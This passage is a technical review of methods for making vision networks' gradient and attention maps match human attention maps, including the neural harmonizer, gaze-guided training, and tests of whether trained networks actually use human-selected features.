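On images made to split one network from another, each of the four networks matched people's answers between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86 per cent of the time. The networks' average had to be close to 50 per cent, because exactly one of the two networks agreed with whichever label a person chose. The informative result is that no single network did much better than the rest, although one could have.

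A fairer test uses images designed to make other networks disagree. On such images, the original four networks matched people 64.6 to 72.0 per cent of the time. Another 17 robust networks, which were not used to create the images, agreed with individual participants 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while pairs of participants agreed 81.3 per cent of the time.

Reznik and colleagues do not think this contradicts the earlier experiments. Adversarial training affects a network's responses only near the training photographs, and their own images came from an image generator and could lie far from any of those photographs. They also cite work from 2025 and 2026 in which researchers used images optimised with robust networks to control the activity of neurons in monkeys.

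The type of robustness may explain part of the difference. All the networks in the 2026 study were trained to withstand a small change to every pixel value, while Gaziv and colleagues mainly used networks trained to withstand changes limited in total size. When they tried networks trained like those in the 2026 study, the effect on people was significantly weaker.

### The neural harmonizer

Robust training improves gradients as a side effect. Fel and colleagues instead trained networks directly to have gradient maps like people's ClickMe maps. Their method, the neural harmonizer, minimises the sum of three terms:

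λ₁ × Σᵢ ‖ z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺ ‖ + classification loss + λ₂ × Σ θ²

The first term measures the mismatch between the network's gradient map, g, and the human map, φ.

- Pᵢ produces a blurred, smaller version of a map. The sum covers several levels of detail, so the maps have to match both in their broad shape and in their finer features.
- z shifts and rescales each map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that only the pattern matters and not the overall size of the gradients.
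- The plus sign replaces negative values with zero, which limits the comparison to places that are brighter than the map's average.
- The double bars give the length of the difference, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values.

For example, if the human map is (0, 2, 4, 2), these steps turn it into (0, 0, 1.41, 0). A gradient map of (0, 20, 40, 20) gives the same result, so the mismatch is 0. A gradient map of (4, 2, 0, 2) becomes (1.41, 0, 0, 0), and the mismatch is 2.

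The second term is the loss used in ordinary training. The third is the sum of the squares of the network's weights, θ, which discourages large weights. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. Only some of the ImageNet training photographs have ClickMe maps, so the researchers left out the first term for the rest.

Harmonized training raised a vision transformer's agreement with people on new photographs from 28.7 to 72.6 per cent of the noise ceiling, a rise in correlation from about 0.19 to 0.48. Its accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, also improved on both measures, while a third, EfficientNetB0, improved greatly in agreement but only slightly in accuracy. Agreement with Clicktionary maps, which came from different photographs, also rose. Fel found that harmonized networks still agreed best with people when the maps were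 16 times coarser, so smoother gradients don't fully explain the improvement.

The gain in accuracy may not come entirely from the human maps. Fel and colleagues confirmed that VGG16 and ResNet50 reached only their published accuracy when trained the same way without the first term, but they do not report this check for the transformer.

*Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) combined the harmonizer's aim with robust training by using gaze maps from bird experts to weight the image changes in adversarial training. The original gradient maps covered the bird's whole body, while the experts had looked mainly at particular parts, such as the head. Stronger training increased the overlap between the brightest parts of the gradient and gaze maps but somewhat reduced accuracy.

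### Training guided by gaze

Researchers can also use human gaze to alter the training photographs, without adding a loss term for the maps. In 2022, the group that had earlier compared Grad-CAM maps with people's first 150 milliseconds of gaze tried this with AlexNet. They recorded where 48 people looked in photographs from 12 categories, then trained some networks on photographs blurred wherever people had rarely looked and others on photographs blurred wherever people had looked most. They compared the networks' Grad-CAM maps with people's gaze on new, unblurred photographs.

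| Training photographs | Share of the image blurred | Accuracy | Median correlation with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | None | 88.3% | 0.24 |
| Blurred where people rarely looked | 76% | 82.2% | 0.23 |
| Blurred where people looked most | 24% | 81.1% | 0.10 |

The researchers made the networks' saliency maps significantly less like human attention, but not significantly more like it. The effect was stronger for photographs with human or animal faces. Networks trained on photographs with the most-viewed areas blurred had maps that favoured faces less, probably because the blur usually covered the faces.

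The lack of improvement does not rule out the method. The researchers kept the earlier layers fixed and retrained only the end of the network, so training could change how Grad-CAM weighted the last convolutional layer's feature maps, but not the maps themselves.

*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, published in April 2026, reports more success with a vision transformer. It used Salicon's mouse-based maps to adjust only the transformer's attention layers, about a third of its parameters. This made the attention weights, combined across layers, more like the human maps. The training changed active attention, so it may not have affected the transformer's gradient map.

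Agreement with the human maps rose on all five similarity measures. It was also higher than for a control network trained the same way, but with each photograph paired with the human map for a different photograph. The shuffled maps would still have taught the control network to favour the middle of the frame, so centre bias cannot explain the difference.

Training made the transformer's attention maps slightly more concentrated, but they remained much more spread out than the human maps. Before training, they were as spread out as an even map covering 87 per cent of the image. Training reduced this to 85 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the human maps. The original transformer gave slightly more weight to large objects than to small ones, whereas people favoured small ones. After training, the transformer also favoured small objects, but less strongly than people did.

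The same approach failed with a convolutional network. The correlation between its Grad-CAM maps and the human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and its accuracy fell from 80.3 to 68.7 per cent. The study suggests that convolutional networks lack a separate attention mechanism that training could adjust. But the training lowered the agreement it was supposed to raise, so the procedure itself may have gone wrong. The harmonizer had already improved agreement in convolutional networks, though with a different kind of map.

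### Different features or only a different map

A harmonized network's high agreement with people shows that the training achieved its aim for the maps, but not that the network now uses the features people use. Training can change a network's maps while its predictions stay the same. For example, the functions 3x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ + 2x₂ have different gradients but give the same output whenever x₁ = x₂.

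The April 2026 study shows how this could happen. Half of its training loss penalised any change in the transformer's final summary of the photograph, from which a fixed last step computes the class scores. This design favoured new attention weights that preserved the transformer's answers. The study's finding that accuracy did not fall is therefore weak evidence for its claim that attention can be made human-like without making the transformer less accurate.

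Several kinds of evidence would show that a network had started to use different features:

- its accuracy on partly hidden images depends on the visible features in the same way as people's does;
- removing the features that people select affects its predictions more than before, and changing the background affects them less;
- the smallest changes that alter its answer fall on the features that people select;
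- its internal responses to images change, although this would be weaker evidence, since a network need not use everything it represents.

The best evidence that harmonization changes more than a network's gradient maps comes from Fel and colleagues' experiment with partly hidden photographs of animals and vehicles. As more of each object became visible, the accuracy of harmonized networks rose more like people's did, especially for the vision transformer. Harmonization had not trained the networks for this task, and the test did not use gradients, so a change in the maps alone could not explain the result. But the experiment did not test whether the networks had become less dependent on backgrounds.

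No study described here removed the human-selected features from photographs and compared a network's predictions before and after training on human maps. The closest is the April 2026 study, which tested its transformer on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection of objects photographed from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds. If the transformer had learned to rely more on objects and less on their usual surroundings, its accuracy on ObjectNet might have improved, but training barely changed its accuracy on either test. It might still have made different mistakes, but these results provide no evidence that it used different features.

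In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested 283 networks on 1,000 photographs, looking for the smallest change to each photograph that altered a network's answer. The changes for harmonized networks matched people's ClickMe maps better than those for any other network. In one photograph of a monkey, they distorted only the face. The changes for all the other networks, including robust ones, affected the surroundings at least as much as the object.

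These changes did alter the networks' answers, so the harmonized gradients reflected features that affected those answers. However, the search followed the gradient, which the harmonizer had trained to be large on the features people select, so it may have missed smaller changes elsewhere. This also makes it harder to interpret the finding that harmonized networks withstood larger changes than ordinary ones, because a search with a misleading gradient would also need larger changes to succeed. Reznik and colleagues created their images with a search that needs no gradients, and a similar search for the smallest changes could settle the question.

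In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) used the internal responses of 135 networks to predict the activity of neurons in two monkeys. Six harmonized networks predicted this activity significantly better than the best of the others, while adversarial training made no difference. The harmonizer therefore changed what the networks represented. The improvement may be smaller elsewhere in the visual system, because the neurons came from regions that respond strongly to faces, and ClickMe players tend to choose the faces of animals.

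Gaziv and colleagues' method could provide another test. Researchers would train the same network with and without the human maps, use each version to compute image changes of equal size, and show people the changed images. If the harmonizer makes a network depend on the features that people use, the changes from the harmonized version should alter people's reports more often.
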